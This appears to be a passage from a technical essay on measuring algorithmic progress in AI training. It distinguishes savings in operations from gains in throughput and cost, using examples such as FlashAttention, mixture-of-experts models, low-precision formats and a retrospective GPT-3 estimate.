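gain in cost efficiency = gain in operation efficiency × gain in throughput × fall in price per chip-hour

Algorithmic progress in the first sense is therefore one factor of progress in the second. If throughput and prices stay fixed, the two are equal. Otherwise, a team that reports only its gain in cost efficiency has not said how much its learning method improved.

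Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this nesting with functions. An investment of i dollars buys a budget of b operations, and that budget produces a model with performance p:

b = f_h(i), p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h is hardware price performance, which turns dollars into operations, and f_a is algorithmic efficiency, which turns operations into performance. The combined function, which they call "compute investment efficiency", corresponds to cost efficiency, while f_a alone corresponds to operation efficiency. Unlike fixed ratios, functions can also represent gains that vary with scale.

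They also give figures that allow a rough check. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a factor of at least 200. According to Pilz and colleagues, the operations needed for that accuracy halved about every nine months, which comes to a factor of 40 over four years. The price performance of GPUs doubled about every two years, a factor of 4 over the same period. Together, the two trends give a factor of 160, which accounts for most of the fall in cost. Better utilisation or cheaper cloud services might explain the rest, but the gap is small enough that it could come from errors in the trend estimates.

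Pilz and colleagues are interested in cost because it determines who can train a model. If the price of the example run falls from $1.40 million to $351,000, more organisations can afford it, which they call the access effect. An organisation with $1.40 million to spend can now pay for a run with four times the effective compute and get a better model, which they call the performance effect. They argue that the performance effect lets the largest investors stay ahead while older capabilities spread.

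Although operation efficiency is part of cost efficiency, it can improve while cost efficiency gets worse. Suppose a new network design halves the operations in the example but suits the chips badly, so utilisation drops from 40% to 15%. The run would take 936,000 chip-hours and cost $1.87 million, a third more than before. A researcher counting operations would record a twofold gain, but a company with a fixed budget would probably stay with the old design.

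Some researchers also draw the line between the factors in a different place. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, separates "logical compute", the work that a scaling law refers to, from the time, power and equipment needed to carry it out:

energy used = logical compute ÷ logical operations per joule

Lu measures logical compute against a dense model that uses one number format throughout. By this measure, kernels and shorter formats increase the operations delivered per joule, just as they increase throughput in the cost formula. A mixture-of-experts design also increases operations per joule, because the reference model is dense. Gundlach and colleagues credit the same design with halving the operations needed, so they would count it under the first meaning. This choice moves the gain from one factor to another without changing the total.

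Lu made this choice because he wants the measure to stay fixed. If engineers redefined compute whenever they found a cheaper way to perform it, the measure would not show their improvements. He also thinks energy is a steadier basis for comparison than a chip's advertised peak speed, which depends on the number format and the conditions the manufacturer assumes.

In Lu's version of the scaling law, the part of the loss that a better model could remove falls in proportion to C^(−κ), where C is logical compute, and his illustration sets κ at 0.063. Halving that part of the loss would then take 2^(1/0.063), or about 60,000, times as much compute. A developer with a fixed energy budget would need nearly 16 doublings of combined efficiency, which by his accounting could come from chips, software or model design.

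### What "cost" includes

When people say AI has become cheaper, they may mean fewer chip-hours on a fixed chip, less money spent on training, or lower prices for users.

Counting chip-hours on a fixed chip comes closest to isolating software progress. If a team trains on H100s before and after a change, newer chips and lower rental prices cannot affect the comparison. The count still reflects better learning methods, kernels, compilers and ways of dividing work among chips. It also reflects a switch to a shorter number format, but this makes the arithmetic faster only if the chip has circuits for that format. The separation isn't perfect, because a faster network between the chips can also reduce chip-hours by raising utilisation.

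A cost in dollars also depends on the chip used and its rental price. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) applies the cost formula to a chip rented at $1.50 an hour, with a peak of 310 trillion operations per second and 40% utilisation. The peak is about that of an A100, and at these values 10^18 operations cost about $3.40. The same number of operations costs $1.40 in the H100 example, even though an H100 is more expensive per hour. Moving from the older chip to the newer one would therefore reduce the cost of a run 2.4-fold without any change in method. Dollar comparisons over long periods usually include such a change of hardware, as when Willison (2026) reports a fall from about $43,000 to $73 in the cost of training GPT-2.

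Better chips have made operations cheaper over many years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that operations per dollar improve by about 1.3 times a year, and that performance per operation, which it calls algorithmic progress, improves by about 3 times. Multiplied together, these rates give about 3.9 times a year, but that may not include everything that lowers costs. For example, if researchers calculate operations per dollar from peak speeds, as they often do, neither rate includes better utilisation.

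Over shorter periods, supply and demand can matter more than technology. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Most people in the market had expected newer chips to push the price down, but demand for AI services grew too quickly. The example run would have cost $1.19 million at the first price and $1.65 million at the second. A team would have had to cut its operations by 28% in those five months to keep its costs level. SemiAnalysis adds that rising rental prices widened the profit margins of companies that already owned chips, so part of the extra money went to profit rather than more computing.

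Prices charged to users are further removed from training because they are mostly for running a finished model. This requires only the forward pass, about two operations per parameter for each token. The example run could produce a model with 30 billion parameters trained on 5.6 trillion tokens. Processing a million tokens with it would take 6 × 10^16 operations. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* notes that utilisation is typically lower when a model generates text, because the chip spends more time fetching numbers from memory. At 10% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, the million tokens would cost the seller about 34 cents.

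Suppose users pay 67 cents, half of which is profit margin. If a competitor then forces the seller to accept a margin of 20%, the price drops to 42 cents. Users see a 1.6-fold improvement, but neither the model nor the chips have changed.

| What changes | Chip-hours on a fixed chip | Dollars for training | Prices charged to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations needed for training | Included | Included | Only if the seller passes on the saving |
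| Operations needed to run the model | Left out | Left out | Included |
| Utilisation | Included | Included | Included, when running the model |
| Number format | Included if the chip supports it | Included | Included |
| Newer chips | Left out | Included | Included |
| Rental prices | Left out | Included | Included |
| The AI seller's profit margin | Left out | Left out | Included |

Researchers sometimes estimate algorithmic progress from prices, after removing the effect of better chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) draws on estimates of how quickly the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen in graduate-level science, competition mathematics and software engineering. Better chips account for a factor of about 1.3 a year, and the rest is counted as algorithmic progress. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the algorithmic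 part is a factor of 3.22 a year on the science benchmark, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.54 to 6.75.

This remainder can include better serving software and thinner profit margins as well as better models. Restricting the estimate to open-weight models probably limits the effect of margins, since several companies can sell access to the same model and compete on price. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats the result as agreeing with Ho and colleagues' pretraining estimate of about 2.7 times a year, and pools it with theirs and other estimates. But Ho and colleagues measured the operations needed to train a model to a given loss, so the resemblance between the two rates may be a coincidence, particularly with such a wide interval. A forecaster could also count better chips twice by taking a fall in prices that still includes them and multiplying it by the growth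 in operations per dollar.

### Retraining GPT-3 on paper

*Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training*, a forum post written about four years after OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, was one of the earliest attempts to estimate both kinds of gain for the same language model. It concluded that OpenAI would by then need about 170 times fewer operations and about 414 times less hardware to train an equally capable model.

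The post started with six things that affect how well a model turns out: the number of chips, their speed, the length of the run, hardware efficiency, algorithmic efficiency and data quality. Hardware efficiency covers utilisation and number formats. The post then split effective compute in two ways:

effective compute = operations × (algorithmic efficiency × data quality)

effective compute = hardware × (hardware efficiency × algorithmic efficiency × data quality)

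Only the second efficiency factor includes hardware efficiency, so an improvement of about 2.4 times in hardware efficiency accounts for the whole gap between 170 and 414.

"Hardware" in the second split means chip-hours weighted by peak 16-bit speed. An hour on an H100 counts as 7.9 hours on a V100, the chip OpenAI used for GPT-3. This weighting removes the benefit of faster chips, so the factor of 414 is roughly a ratio of chip-hours on a fixed chip.

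The estimate for hardware efficiency began with the original run, in which 10,000 V100s performed 3.14 × 10^23 operations in 14.8 days. This implies a utilisation of 19.6%. By the time of the post, Google had reached 46.2% with PaLM, and MosaicML had reached 40% on H100s. Raising utilisation from 19.6% to 40% roughly doubles efficiency, and 8-bit formats could increase it further. The post estimated a 2.5-fold gain, with an 80% chance that the true factor was between 1.7 and 3.3.

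The other gains were factors of 2.5 for improvements to the Transformer, 2.5 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for Chinchilla's better balance between parameters and data, 2.2 for better data and 3.5 for methods that OpenAI had presumably discovered but not published. Each figure was the middle of a range. The author sampled repeatedly from the ranges and multiplied the results, so the final medians differ somewhat from the product of these figures.

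The improvement looks much larger in chip-hours and dollars because an H100 is much faster than a V100. The original run took 3.55 million V100-hours. The imagined one would take about 1,085 H100-hours, or 3,300 times fewer. At $2 an hour, it would cost about $2,200. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate of at least $4.6 million for the original, so the cost would fall by a factor of about 2,100. The cost would fall less than the chip-hours because an hour on an H100 costs more than an hour on a V100 did.

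Nobody carried out this run, and the estimate was probably too optimistic. MosaicML claimed in 2022 that it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the original price, which is still about 200 times $2,200. According to the post, published gains often shrink in larger models. The largest factor, for OpenAI's unpublished methods, was a guess. Without it, the totals would be about 49 and 118, closer to the 28 and 93 that the post derived from an Epoch AI model for the same four years.

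Later research also suggests a smaller gain from changes to the Transformer. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a more recent forum post that draws on Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, estimates a gain of 2 to 3 times from mixture-of-experts designs, about the same as the earlier estimate. But it gives a combined gain of less than 1.5 times for five other changes, most of which the older post had included in its factor of 2.5. Replacing 2.5 with 1.5 would reduce the 170-fold saving in operations to about 100-fold. The hardware figure would fall in the same proportion, so the ratio between the two would not change.

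According to the source of the GPT-3 estimate, effective compute is useful for forecasting but too fuzzy, at least for the time being, to be a central concept in regulation. One reason given is that the efficiency factor depends on the choice of test. Averaging many benchmarks doesn't solve this, because someone still has to choose a target score, and a target of 50% may give a different factor from a target of 90%.

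Efficiency gains are also hard to measure for new abilities. GPT-3 could not process images however much compute it was given, so the gain in efficiency since 2020, measured by that ability, would be infinite.

These objections apply to both ways of splitting effective compute, since both require deciding when two models are equally capable. A regulator can avoid them by limiting raw operations instead, but as methods improve, the same limit allows more capable models. The post suggested that governments might therefore have to adjust such limits every year or two, which would again require estimating how quickly efficiency was rising.

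## Whether kernels, compilers and number formats count

Some techniques change only how many operations a run needs, or only how many its chips perform per hour. Others improve one and worsen the other, so they can count as algorithmic progress under only one of the two meanings.

### Fusion, compilers and optimisers

Kernel fusion changes only throughput. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes compute-bound steps, in which arithmetic takes most of the time, from memory-bound steps, in which moving numbers to and from memory takes most of the time. Large matrix multiplications are usually compute-bound, and most of a model's other steps are memory-bound.

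Suppose an A100 has to add a constant to every number in a long list. With 16-bit numbers, each addition requires the chip to read two bytes and write two. Its main memory can move at most about 2 trillion bytes per second, which allows 500 billion additions per second, less than 0.2% of the A100's 16-bit peak. If two similar steps follow, three separate kernels each read and write the whole list. A fused kernel does all three steps in one pass and takes about a third of the time. The number of operations stays the same, so for this part of the model, operation efficiency doesn't change, while throughput roughly triples.

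Simple fusion helps less in training, Dao and colleagues note, because the kernels still have to save intermediate results for the backward pass.

Software can nevertheless make a large difference to a whole run. Dao and colleagues report that training the small version of GPT-2 on eight A100s took 9.5 days with HuggingFace's software and 4.7 days with NVIDIA's Megatron-LM, both widely used packages. Both models reached a perplexity of 18.2, or a loss of 2.90 (perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss). Because the chips were the same, the Megatron-LM run cost about half as much.

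A compiler upgrade may only require installing a new version. In 2024, contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun, who compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible, gained 9% in speed by switching to a newer version of PyTorch.

A better optimiser mainly reduces operations, because the model reaches the same loss in fewer steps. The optimiser's own arithmetic takes little time. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the training time of a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. Each training step took 19.9 seconds, of which the optimiser took 0.29. If a new optimiser halved the number of steps but its own arithmetic took twice as long per step, cost efficiency would improve by a factor of 1.97 instead of 2.

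Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested both kinds of technique in the same experiment. They trained a model with about 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps, then counted how many steps each modified version needed to match the original model's loss. Layer normalisation, which rescales the model's intermediate values, gave a gain of 1.42, and a newer way of encoding the order of tokens gave 1.35. The attention kernel FlashAttention gave a gain of 1.00 but cut training time from 484 minutes to 320.

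### FlashAttention

For a passage of N tokens, attention computes a table of N × N scores, one for each pair of tokens. A standard implementation writes this table to the GPU's main memory, then reads it back to convert each row of scores into proportions that add up to one, a step called softmax. It then writes the proportions to memory and reads them back to combine information from different tokens.

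FlashAttention never writes out the full table. It divides the work into tiles that fit in the small on-chip memory, and finishes with one before loading the next. An A100 has only 192 kilobytes of this memory in each of its 108 processors, but this memory is about ten times as fast as the main memory.

Softmax makes this difficult, because each proportion depends on the total for the whole row. FlashAttention therefore keeps a running maximum and a running total for each row and rescales its earlier results as new tiles arrive. The result is exact, apart from ordinary rounding. The backward pass needs the table again, and FlashAttention recalculates it from the saved totals instead of fetching it from memory.

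Dao and colleagues measured the effect on attention in a medium-sized GPT-2 with passages of 1,024 tokens:

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Operations executed | 66.6 billion | 75.2 billion |
| Data moved to and from main memory | 40.3 GB | 4.4 GB |
| Time | 41.7 ms | 7.3 ms |

With FlashAttention, the chip executes 13% more operations but finishes 5.7 times faster. The gain in operation efficiency is 0.89 under the executed count and 1 under the model count, so neither count reflects the time saved.

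Computer scientists would readily call FlashAttention an algorithm, and Dao and colleagues analyse it mathematically, but they count memory accesses instead of operations. Standard attention moves an amount of data proportional to at least N², while FlashAttention moves an amount proportional to N²d²/M, where N is the length of the passage, d is the length of the vectors that attention compares, and M is the size of the on-chip memory. Since d² is usually much smaller than M, the saving is large. They also prove that no exact method can improve on this growth rate for every size of on-chip memory. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, notes that FlashAttention's arithmetic and data traffic both still grow with the square of the passage length. Only the memory needed to hold the results grows in proportion to the length.

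The gain for a whole model is smaller, because attention is only part of the computation. Training the small GPT-2 took 2.7 days with FlashAttention, compared with 4.7 days with Megatron-LM. For BERT-large, a language model that works with shorter passages, FlashAttention cut a record training time of 20.0 minutes to 17.4.

Researchers do not always keep this kind of gain separate from savings in operations. Sanderson and colleagues assign FlashAttention a formal compute-equivalent gain of 1 and list its speedup of 2 to 4 times separately. But Josephson, a member of the same team, names FlashAttention in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) as one of three advances that together gave a gain of about 3.5. That figure comes from a smaller model and counts training steps, so FlashAttention's speed cannot have contributed to it. The other two advances had gains of 1.84 and 1.87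 on that model, which multiply to 3.43.

Approximate attention often reduces the number of operations without running faster. These methods skip or compress much of the table, so the number of operations grows roughly in line with the passage length. Dao and colleagues observe that many of them are no faster than standard attention, largely because their designers ignored memory traffic. On a set of tasks with passages of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, an approximate method called Reformer ran 1.3 times as fast as a standard Transformer with a slightly lower average score, while FlashAttention ran 2.4 times as fast with a slightly higher one. As passages get longer, the approximate methods' saving in operations eventually outweighs their overheads. Their running times began to cross FlashAttention's at between 512 and 1,024 tokens.

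The operation count for attention also depends on a convention. A language model predicting the next token may use only earlier tokens, so nearly half of the N × N table is irrelevant. Some kernels calculate the whole table and discard that half, while FlashAttention can skip it. For DeepSeek's model, Zhao and colleagues report a utilisation of 43.7% when they count the whole table and 38.9% when they count only the part the model uses. Switching conventions during a comparison would therefore make throughput appear to change by 12%.

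### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts design reduces the operations needed for a given result but makes high throughput harder to achieve. *Switch Transformers* (2021) compared a dense model, T5-Base, with mixture-of-experts versions, which divide tokens among sub-networks called experts and used about the same number of operations per token. A version with 64 experts took 60,000 steps to reach the quality that T5-Base reached after 450,000, a 7.5-fold gain in operation efficiency.

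The experts are spread across many chips, so tokens have to travel over a network to reach them. On the same hardware, T5-Base trained on 1,600 examples per second and a version with 128 experts trained on 1,000. If the 64-expert version had slowed down by the same proportion, it would have cut training time by a factor of 4.7. The paper reports a factor of about seven, so the 64-expert version must have slowed down much less.

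Some of the lost speed comes from padding. Software gives each expert a fixed number of slots, but tokens do not divide evenly among experts, so developers often add spare slots, which use operations even when empty. The 128-expert model trained on 1,000 examples per second with no spare slots, and 860 with twice as many slots as an even division would require.

Executing fewer operations does not reliably increase speed. In an older mixture-of-experts design, cutting the number of slots from 2 times to 1.25 times the even share reduced the operations executed but also lowered the speed from 840 to 790 examples per second. A footnote in *Switch Transformers* explains that measured speed depends on low-level details of the implementation as well as on the algorithm.

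DeepSeek-V3, which Zhao and colleagues describe, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Training it took about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's dense 405-billion-parameter Llama. But according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), communication between machines took about as long as the computation, so the chips would have spent about half their time waiting if they had done one after the other.

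DeepSeek's engineers wrote a schedule called DualPipe that runs communication and computation at the same time, and they set aside 20 processors on each chip for communication. They also limited each token to experts on at most four machines. This limit is hard to classify because it changes the model's mathematics in order to raise throughput.

Researchers who use training time to estimate the gain from mixture-of-experts designs mix these effects together. Sanderson and colleagues define their gain in operations, but the top of their range for this design, a factor of 11, comes from comparing DeepSeek-V3's 2.79 million chip-hours with the 30.84 million for Llama's 405-billion-parameter model. They warn that the chips and other algorithms differed too. Both models trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the ratio in operations is about 10. The two ratios are close partly by coincidence,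 since DeepSeek also used a shorter number format.

### Larger batches

A batch is the set of passages a model processes before each update to its parameters. A larger batch gives a more reliable estimate of how the parameters should change, so the model needs fewer updates. Beyond a certain size, though, extra passages mostly repeat information from the others.

Kaplan and colleagues described this trade-off with a "critical" batch size, B_crit:

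operations = minimum operations × (1 + B / B_crit)

updates = minimum updates × (1 + B_crit / B)

Here B is the batch size. Raising it from a quarter of the critical size to the critical size increases the operations by 60%, from 1.25 to 2 times the minimum, and reduces the updates by 60%, from 5 to 2 times the minimum.

If the team also uses four times as many chips, each update takes about as long as before and the run finishes in 40% of the time, but it uses 60% more chip-hours. A larger batch can therefore shorten training by weeks while making both operation efficiency and cost efficiency worse.

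A larger batch saves chip-hours only if it raises throughput by more than it raises the number of operations. Throughput rises somewhat because part of each step is fixed overhead. In DeepSeek-V3's 19.9-second steps, chips sat idle for 2.06 seconds waiting for work from other chips. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, this idle time does not grow when a step includes more data. Doubling the batch would spread the idle time and the optimiser's 0.29 seconds over twice as many tokens, raising throughput by about 6%. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, that would save chip-hours only if the original batch was less than about a fifteenth of the critical size.

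### Training with 8-bit numbers

Shorter number formats are the most difficult case, because they raise the chip's peak speed and leave the operation count roughly unchanged.

DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of DeepSeek-V3's matrix multiplications, in both the forward and backward passes. It kept more sensitive parts of the model, including attention and normalisation, in 16 or 32 bits. The optimiser kept a more precise copy of the parameters so small updates would not be rounded away.

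The main problem was outliers. To fit a group of numbers into an 8-bit format, software scales them so that the largest one matches the largest value the format can represent. One unusually large number therefore pushes the others towards zero. DeepSeek limited this effect by scaling small groups separately, in sets of 128 numbers for the model's intermediate values and 128-by-128 blocks for its parameters.

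The chip's arithmetic was also too imprecise. Matrix multiplication adds up thousands of products, but for 8-bit inputs the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of the running total. In a test with 4,096 products in each sum, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek's kernels therefore moved the partial totals to 32-bit storage after every 128 products. In trials on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the loss stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit run's.

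In theory, 8-bit arithmetic doubles the speed of these multiplications. DeepSeek-V3's measured throughput was 385 trillion useful operations per second on each chip, or 38.9% of the 16-bit peak. Meta's dense Llama 3.1 reached about the same with 16-bit numbers, so DeepSeek's 8-bit run was no faster per operation than a good 16-bit run of a dense model. The most likely explanation is that the 8-bit format made up for time lost to communication, which the H800's slower links would have increased.

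A researcher can attribute the gain from a shorter number format to hardware, to software or to neither. In the earlier H100 example, the 8-bit run was 1.5 times as fast, with twice the peak speed but 30% utilisation instead of 40%. If the researcher measures the 8-bit run against the 8-bit peak, the hardware seems to have improved by a factor of 2 and the software to have got worse by a quarter. If the researcher uses the 16-bit peak for both runs, the hardware has not changed and utilisation has risen from 40% to 60%, so the whole gain belongs to software. If the researcher measures chips by their 16-bit peaks and algorithms by operation counts, the gain appears in neither measure.

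The history of 8-bit training supports giving software at least some of the credit. NVIDIA's software had supported 8-bit training for some time, but Zhao and colleagues say that no open-source large model used it before DeepSeek-V3. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024), a study of how 8-bit formats affect training stability, argues that DeepSeek would not have needed to write special kernels if earlier methods had been stable enough to save money. On this view, the faster circuits were of little use until someone found a way to train with them.

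But work done in software can move into hardware. Zhao and colleagues asked chip makers to support the scaling of small groups of numbers in future hardware, and they cite NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB200, as an example. On those chips, the hardware does much of what DeepSeek had to do with its own kernels.

### Training with 4-bit numbers

A 4-bit format leaves much less room for error. The one in NVIDIA's report *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with a plus or minus sign. Each block of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor, and a further 32-bit factor applies to the whole matrix.

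Suppose the largest number in a block is 0.03. Dividing it by a scale factor of 0.005 gives 6, the top of the range. Another number in the block, 0.011, becomes 2.2, which rounds to 2 and is scaled back to 0.010. If the block also contained an outlier of 0.3, the scale factor would have to be 0.05, and the 0.011 would become 0.22 and round to zero. Small blocks help because fewer numbers share a scale factor with an outlier.

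NVIDIA's recipe combines four measures:

- About 16% of the model's linear layers, which contain most of its matrix multiplications, stay in 16 bits. Most of these are at the end of the model.
- Before calculating how to change the parameters, the software mixes each group of 16 numbers with a random transformation that spreads outliers across the group. The matrix multiplication cancels out the transformation.
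- Parameters share scale factors in blocks of 16 by 16, so the forward and backward passes use the same rounded values.
- Gradients, the numbers that tell the optimiser how to change the parameters, round up or down at random. A value of 2.2 becomes 2 four times out of five and 3 once out of five, so the average is correct.

NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in this way and compared it with an 8-bit run. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1% higher for most of training and just over 1.5% higher near the end. Removing any one of the four measures raised the loss.

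A loss gap of 1% or 2% can represent a lot of training. In a separate test on an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, NVIDIA compared its format with MXFP4, an older 4-bit format. NVIDIA's format gave a loss about 1.5% above that of a 16-bit run, and MXFP4 gave one about 2.5% above. The MXFP4 model needed 36% more tokens to match the loss of the NVIDIA-format model. If each further percentage point also takes 36% more tokens to close, the NVIDIA-format model would need nearly 60% more tokens, and therefore operations, to match the 16-bit run.

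*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* lists 4-bit matrix multiplication as four times as fast as 16-bit on GB200 chips, but it does not report the speed of a full training run. If linear layers took up 70% of the time in a 16-bit run and 85% of their work moved to 4 bits, the run would be about 1.8 times as fast. If it also needed 60% more tokens to reach the same loss, most of that saving would be lost, and cost efficiency would improve by a factor of about 1.1.

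The result looks much better if the team wants the same capability instead. The 12-billion-parameter model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for the 8-bit model. It did better on average in mathematics and worse in coding, where it scored 56.7 against 59.5. NVIDIA suspects the difference in coding is due to noise. If task scores are equal, the team needs no extra tokens and keeps the full 1.8-fold gain.

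*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a later model, gives further evidence that changing the number format can affect loss and capability differently. NVIDIA tried switching from 4 to 8 bits near the end of training, which improved the loss but not the task scores, so it trained the final model in 4 bits throughout.

Later runs also had smaller loss gaps. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) combined techniques from several recipes and tested them on two models with a trillion tokens each. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) gives results for a mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion active parameters. The largest run is in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), for which NVIDIA trained a mixture-of-experts model with 550 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, mostly in 4 bits.

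| 4-bit run | Compared with | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion parameters, NVIDIA's 2025 recipe | 8-bit run | Under 1%, then just over 1.5% near the end |
| 8 billion parameters, Agrusa and colleagues | 16-bit run | Under 1.2% |
| 30 billion parameters (3 billion active), Agrusa and colleagues | 16-bit run | Under 0.81% |
| 8 billion active parameters, *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* | 16-bit run | Under 0.6% |
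| 550 billion parameters (55 billion active), *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 16-bit continuations of the same run | Under 0.4% on average |

The gap seems to shrink in larger models, but the runs differ in design and recipe as well as size. The comparison for the largest model, which has 550 billion parameters, is also indirect. NVIDIA took copies of the 4-bit model at three points in training, switched them to 16 bits for 74 billion tokens and measured how much their loss improved. It did not train a second model in 16 bits from the start, so the comparison would miss any lasting harm that 4-bit training had already done.

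Developers can lower precision only so far. When Agrusa and colleagues put every linear layer of the 8-billion-parameter model into 4 bits, training broke down after about 300 billion tokens. Their ranking of recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first, so short experiments may make a new format look better than it is. The same paper cites theoretical work on low precision, which treats rounding errors in the forward pass as similar to having fewer parameters, and biased errors in the backward pass as similar to having less data.

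### Weighting operations by their length

So far, an operation on 4-bit numbers has counted the same as one on 16-bit numbers. US export controls on chips instead use "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation.

For an H100, the 16-bit rating is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The 8-bit rating is the same, because the peak is twice as high and the numbers are half as long. A GB200 also has the same rating in 4 bits as in 16, because its 4-bit arithmetic is four times as fast. For the newer GB300, *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* reports 4-bit arithmetic six times as fast as 16-bit, which makes the 4-bit rating 50% higher.

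The export-control measure applies to chips, but a researcher could weight the operations in a training run in the same way. A run of 10^24 operations would count as 1.6 × 10^25 in 16 bits, 8 × 10^24 in 8 bits and 4 × 10^24 in 4 bits. Switching to a shorter format would then reduce the weighted operations needed, so it would count as algorithmic progress in the first sense. It would not raise throughput on an H100 or GB200, measured in weighted operations per second. The weighting does not change the cost of the run.

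| Ideal switch from 16 to 4 bits | Gain in operation efficiency | Gain in throughput | Gain in cost efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200, unweighted | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| GB200, weighted by bits | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GB300, unweighted | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| GB300, weighted by bits | 4 | 1.5 | 6 |

Real runs gain less because they mix formats. If 85% of the work in the linear layers uses 4 bits and the rest uses 16, the average is 5.8 bits, and the weighted gain for those layers is about 2.8.

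Weighting operations by bit length makes sense for comparing chips' capacity, because a chip can usually do more short operations than long ones in the same time. It is less suitable for measuring learning, because it counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one. In NVIDIA's experiments, a model trained mostly with 4-bit operations scored about as well on most tasks as one trained with the same number of longer operations.

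### The verdicts

These verdicts apply if the chips support the technique and the team wants the same result as before. Operations are unweighted except where noted in the table.

| Technique | Operations needed | Throughput | Cost | Progress in which sense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel fusion | Same | Higher | Lower | Cost efficiency only |
| Compiler upgrade | Same | Higher | Lower | Cost efficiency only |
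| Better optimiser | Fewer | Slightly lower | Lower | Both |
| FlashAttention | Same, though the chip executes more | Higher | Lower | Cost efficiency only |
| Approximate attention, if quality holds | Fewer | Lower | Lower for long passages | Operation efficiency, and cost efficiency for long passages |
| Mixture of experts | Fewer | Lower | Usually lower | Usually both |
| Larger batch | More | Slightly higher | Usually higher, though the run may take fewer days | Usually neither |
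| 8-bit training | About the same | Higher | Lower | Cost efficiency only, or both if weighted by bits |
| 4-bit training | More at equal loss, about the same at equal task scores | Higher | Lower | Cost efficiency only, or both if weighted by bits |

### Techniques that make new things possible

As with GPT-3 and images, neither ratio can account for a result that the old method could not reach. This limitation matters most for techniques that save memory.

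Path-X is a test in which a model sees an image one pixel at a time, as a sequence of about 16,000 tokens, and has to decide whether a path connects two points. Before FlashAttention, every Transformer that researchers tried on it either ran out of memory or did no better than guessing. With FlashAttention, Dao and colleagues reached 61.4% accuracy. FlashAttention's gain is 1 under the model count, and its gain in training time can't be calculated because none of the earlier Transformers succeeded at the task.

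The obstacle was arguably the chip's memory and not the algorithm, since standard attention could have handled Path-X on a chip with enough memory, or far more slowly by moving data to slower storage. In principle, cost efficiency could include this as a very large gain, but the figure would depend on a run that nobody would pay for, and it would change with the chip's memory.

The ratios can sometimes reflect part of the benefit indirectly. Dao and colleagues used the memory that FlashAttention saved to train the small GPT-2 on passages of 4,096 tokens instead of 1,024. Perplexity fell from 18.2 to 17.5, which means the loss fell by about 1.3%. Training took 3.6 days, compared with 4.7 days for Megatron-LM on the shorter passages. A researcher comparing runs at equal loss could record this as progress, but would probably attribute it to the longer passages rather than to the kernel that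 made them practical.

Changes to attention itself can have a similar effect when a finished model generates text. To avoid repeating work, the model keeps a KV cache, which stores intermediate values for every token it has processed. DeepSeek-V3 compresses these values to about 70 kilobytes per token, according to Zhao and colleagues, while Llama's 405-billion-parameter model needs 516. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, the cache takes up about 7 gigabytes with DeepSeek-V3 and 52 with Llama. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the larger cache leaves much less room for other users' conversations or for the model.

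Multi-query attention, an earlier way of shrinking the cache, appears to reduce efficiency if researchers measure only training. In the experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, its gain in operation efficiency was 0.67 on a model with about 50 million parameters and 0.93 on the one with 110 million. But they also cite the original tests of the method, in which the time to generate a token fell from 46 microseconds to 3.8. Faster generation can later benefit training, because developers often teach models to reason by having them generate many attempts and rewarding the good ones. Zhao and colleagues describe generation speed as a critical bottleneck in that process.

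## How far apart the two measures are in practice

Separating savings in operations from gains in throughput requires a series of training runs with the same target and the same chips. Companies rarely publish enough detail about their runs to allow this, but a public competition called the NanoGPT speedrun comes close to providing such a series.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Contestants train a small language model on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, until its loss on held-out text falls to 3.28. Everyone uses eight H100 GPUs, and the shortest training time wins (METR, 2026). Contestants may change the network design, the optimiser, the training settings and the kernels. The main track started from the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters.

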